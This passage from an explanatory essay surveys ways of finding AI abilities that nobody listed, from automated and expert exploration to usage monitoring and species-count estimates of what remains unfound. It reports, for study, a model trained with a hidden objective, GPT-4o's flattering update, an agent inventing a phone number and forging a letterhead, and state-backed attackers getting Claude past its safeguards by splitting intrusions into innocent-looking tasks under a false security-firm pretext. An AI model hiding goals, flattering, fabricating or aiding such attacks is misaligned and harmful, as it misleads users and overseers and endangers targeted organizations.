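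The paper describes several limits of the method. Other people can't easily reproduce a run, and a few runs are too few to rank models or show how reliable they are. Judging the results takes experts and a lot of time. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved by itself, and a later agent may find the answer on the internet. Most of these limits matter less for finding unlisted abilities than for comparing models, because a single occurrence is enough to cause concern. A more serious limit is that readers can overlook things, because the record of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (pieces of text). The invented phone number went unnoticed until a later review. A run also can't reveal abilities that the task gives the agent no occasion to use, such as blackmail when the task is to publish an app.

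### Letting one model explore another

A model can propose thousands of short tasks, whereas people can supervise only a few long ones. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", explore another, the "subject". The process starts with a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist reads a random sample of earlier tasks, proposes a new type of task, and writes code to present and score it. It adjusts the task's difficulty to the subject and discards the task if it is too similar to existing ones. The subject then attempts the task several times. Consistent success is recorded as an ability and consistent failure as a weakness. At the end, the scientist writes a report that highlights surprising results.

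With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about 10 cents per task. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but failed to do three arithmetic operations in a row. In a survey, people judged 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scoring agreed fairly well with human scoring, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of the scorer's "correct" verdicts that were right with the share of correct answers that it marked correct, and a perfect score is 1.

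The scorer was slightly too generous, and it agreed with people less on very difficult tasks, where a surprising strength would show up. For example, in one of the published successes, GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three views of it. Read literally, the front view shows a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, so the object is 7 units tall, but the side view gives its height as 5, so no object fits both views. GPT-4o described a pyramid anyway, and Lu and colleagues present the answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

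The scientist's blind spots are a larger concern. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, it found 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups. Many were in areas GPT-4o had already explored in itself, but some were in new areas, such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echoes. Repeated runs with GPT-4o as the scientist produced similar collections of tasks. Lu and colleagues interpret this consistency as a sign of reliability, but it also suggests that running the same scientist again won't fill its gaps. They recommend using several different models, which should help, although models trained on much the same text probably share some blind spots.

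About 20 percent of GPT-4o's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so it had not exhausted even the areas it explored. Every task was a single text prompt with a text answer. The method would therefore have missed the office assistant's skill with letterheads, and anything that depended on mailbox access.

Newer models should be better scientists, but they may not follow up on unexpected discoveries. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions where agents would come across them during a task. On the Terminal-Bench benchmark, agents found the solutions in 79 to 81 percent of runs but used them in only 37 to 50 percent. On another benchmark, AppWorld, they saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90 percent of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7 percent. Some agents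 may have thought that using it would be cheating. Even so, agents that ignore odd and useful discoveries this often are poorly suited to searching for unexpected abilities.

Exploring a model is also a form of open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a later CRUX study, tested agents on this kind of work. The agents received the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each, and $3,000 to spend on the model. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the two papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the money unspent. When automated reviewers criticized the research, the agents mostly added caveats.

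Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work and could compare it with their own answers. However, an agent based on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. For now, it seems sensible to let models build and run many tests and have people decide which odd results deserve more attention.

### Experts without a script

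An expert can also use a model for days and follow up on whatever seems strange, which produces a set of observations rather than a score. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* says that outside evaluators often find things that a company's red team (people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses) misses when it concentrates on known threats. This is plausible, but the paper gives no count to support it.

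An experiment Anthropic published in March 2025 provides a better measure. Its researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate without telling them what it was. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. This is encouraging for investigators with full access, although the teams knew there was something to find. It is less encouraging for outsiders, who rarely get that access.

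An expert's impression is easy to overrule. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and began to withdraw it within days. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But according to the company's own account, the automated tests and a small trial with users had looked good, and none of its release tests measured flattery. Flattery is a behavior, not an ability, but like the forged letterhead, it was not on the list. A company that wants to benefit from this kind of exploration should decide beforehand what to do when an expert is uneasy and the scores are fine.

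Experts' expectations also limit what they try. Seunghyun Lee had dismissed an attack plan as too complex, but Claude Mythos Preview later carried it out. A computer security specialist is also unlikely to notice that a model has become very good at identifying anonymous writers.

### Learning from real use

Users collectively try far more things than any team of experts. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying how people use its models. A model summarizes conversations and groups similar ones, so analysts can see what people are doing without reading their messages. Clio helped the company find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results, although no single conversation broke the rules.

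In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more serious case. A group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers had divided the operation into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic detected this criminal use of a combined ability by monitoring accounts, but only after some of the break-ins had happened. Monitoring also misses people who download a model and run it on their own computers, because the developer receives no record of that use.

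Staged release is meant to provide some of this information before everyone has access. How much it provides depends on how many early users there are and who they are. If one user in 10,000 would come across a particular ability, a first stage with 1,000 users has about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, and a 95 percent chance would take about 30,000 users. Mythos Preview's first partners could use it only for cybersecurity, so they were unlikely to find out whether it was also good at fraud.

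Incident reporting is the last chance to learn of an ability that every other method has missed. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories between 2 and 15 days to send a first report of a serious incident, depending on the type of harm. Authorities can learn from these reports about dangers that no developer had considered. But someone must first realize that a model was involved, and a firm that pays a false invoice written by a model may never learn where it came from.

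### Estimating how much is still unfound

None of these methods shows when a search is complete. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count the species in a forest, and they have a simple way to estimate how many they have missed. Let *S* be the number of different species found, *f*₁ the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. The estimated total is

*S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

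Suppose several teams search a model independently and find 40 abilities, 12 of them once and 6 twice. The estimated total is 40 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 52, so about 12 abilities remain unfound. The formula estimates the number unfound from the abilities found once or twice, because these reveal much more about what the teams missed than abilities found many times. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) describes a classic set of trapping data from the naturalist Corbet, in which 118 species appeared once and 74 twice. By the formula, at least 94 more species were never trapped. The approach also works for words. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) reports an estimate that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words that do not appear in his surviving works.

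The formula is exact, on average, if every ability is equally easy to find. Suppose there are *N* abilities and each turns up λ times on average, independently of the others. The expected number that never turn up is *N*e^(−λ), the number that turn up once is *N*λe^(−λ), and the number that turn up twice is *N*λ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the expected number found once and dividing by twice the expected number found twice gives *N*e^(−λ), the expected number never found. If some abilities are harder to find than others, the true number is higher than the formula gives. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, prove this for random, independent samples using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

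The estimate is therefore a lower bound, and it can be far below the true total. Suppose the model in the example has 200 further abilities, each with only a 1 percent chance of being found anywhere in the search. The teams would find about two of them, probably once each. They would then have 42 findings, with 14 seen once and 6 seen twice, and the estimate would rise from 52 to 58, while the true total would be about 252.

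Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought the formula to software testing. Programs called fuzzers feed millions of random inputs to a piece of software to see whether it crashes. Böhme treats each route that an input can take through the code as a species. In one example, a fuzzer spent a week testing software that reads images. The estimates at two points in the week can be compared with what it eventually found:

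| Time | Routes found | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 6,371 |
| 24 hours | about 5,090 | 95 | 42 | about 5,200 |
| One week | 5,392 | – | – | 5,408 |

The estimate after 12 hours was well above the later ones, so even a "lower bound" can be too high in a particular case. This fuzzer concentrates on inputs similar to those that have already led to new routes, which breaks the assumption that the chance of finding each route stays the same. After 24 hours the estimate was slightly too low. In tests on six programs, Böhme found that the estimates became more accurate as the search went on.

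Dividing *f*₁ by the total number of observations also gives the approximate chance that the next observation will be new. After 12 hours, the chance was 447 in 63.6 million, or one new route for every 142,000 inputs. If the 40 abilities in the example came from 150 reports, the chance that the next report describes a new ability would be 12/150, or 8 percent, which would be a good reason to keep looking.

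In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied a related formula to language models. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, checked the answers against reference works, and counted how often each theorem appeared. GPT-3.5 Turbo named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702. But more of GPT-4o's theorems appeared rarely, and its estimated total, including theorems it had not named, was higher, at 1,189 compared with 1,064. If the estimates are right, counting only the theorems each model named would rank the two models in the wrong order.

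Li and colleagues say that models' answers typically reveal 20 to 50 percent of their knowledge, but in the theorem results, seven of the nine models had already named more than half of their estimated total. The team also estimated what would appear in 100 times as many answers, but checked such predictions only up to three times as many. Böhme cites a proof that, in general, estimates of this kind can be reliable only up to about log *n* times the original sample of *n*, which is a factor of about 12 for 600,000 answers.

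Theorems are also much easier to count than abilities. Anyone can look up whether two names refer to the same theorem, but forging letterheads and forging signatures could be one ability or two. If the teams count them as two, *f*₁ may rise, which would raise the estimate. Li and colleagues accept that their method suits only knowledge that people can count and check, and that it would be hard to apply even to techniques of proof.

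The estimate is least trustworthy when all the searchers look in the same place. Suppose the teams in the example repeat what they read in one another's reports, so that 8 of the 12 abilities seen once are seen twice. Then *f*₁ falls to 4 and *f*₂ rises to 14, and the estimate drops from 52 to less than 41. The search looks almost complete although nobody has found anything new. Independent teams can have the same problem if they all use only text. As Böhme points out, a net doesn't catch animals smaller than its mesh, and the estimate covers only what the searchers could have found. The estimate also doesn't show whether any of the missing abilities is dangerous.

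### Before release or after

Several of these methods can find an ability before the public has access to the model, while others depend on the public to find it. No study seems to compare all of them on the same model, so the ratings in the table are rough judgments.

| Method | Unlisted ability | Under-elicited ability | Combined ability | Setting-dependent ability | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
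| Open-world evaluation | By luck, if someone reads the record closely | Good, since people can clear obstacles | Good for the chosen task | Good for the chosen setting | Before release, if evaluators have access |
| Automated discovery | Good for text tasks the scientist can think of | Weak, since each task gets little effort | Sometimes | Weak without tools | Before release |
| Expert exploration | Good in the experts' own fields | Good, given enough time | Sometimes | Only with the right tools | Before and after |
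| Staged release | Only what the first users try | Fair | Fair | Only in the first users' settings | During release |
| Usage analysis | Good once people use the ability | Good, since users try many prompts | Good if analysts connect separate conversations | Good | After release |
| Incident reporting | Only after visible harm | Only after visible harm | Only after visible harm | Only after visible harm | After release |

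Developers could replace these judgments with measurements by extending Anthropic's experiment from hidden objectives to hidden abilities. They could train a model in several harmless skills it would otherwise lack, such as writing in an invented code, and give it to searchers who don't know what the skills are. For abilities that are not on a list, the share of these skills that each method found would be a first estimate of *q*, the chance of bringing out an ability that the model has. The estimate would be rough, because hidden skills may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by themselves. But if a method missed most of the skills, developers would have little reason to be reassured when it found nothing in a new model.
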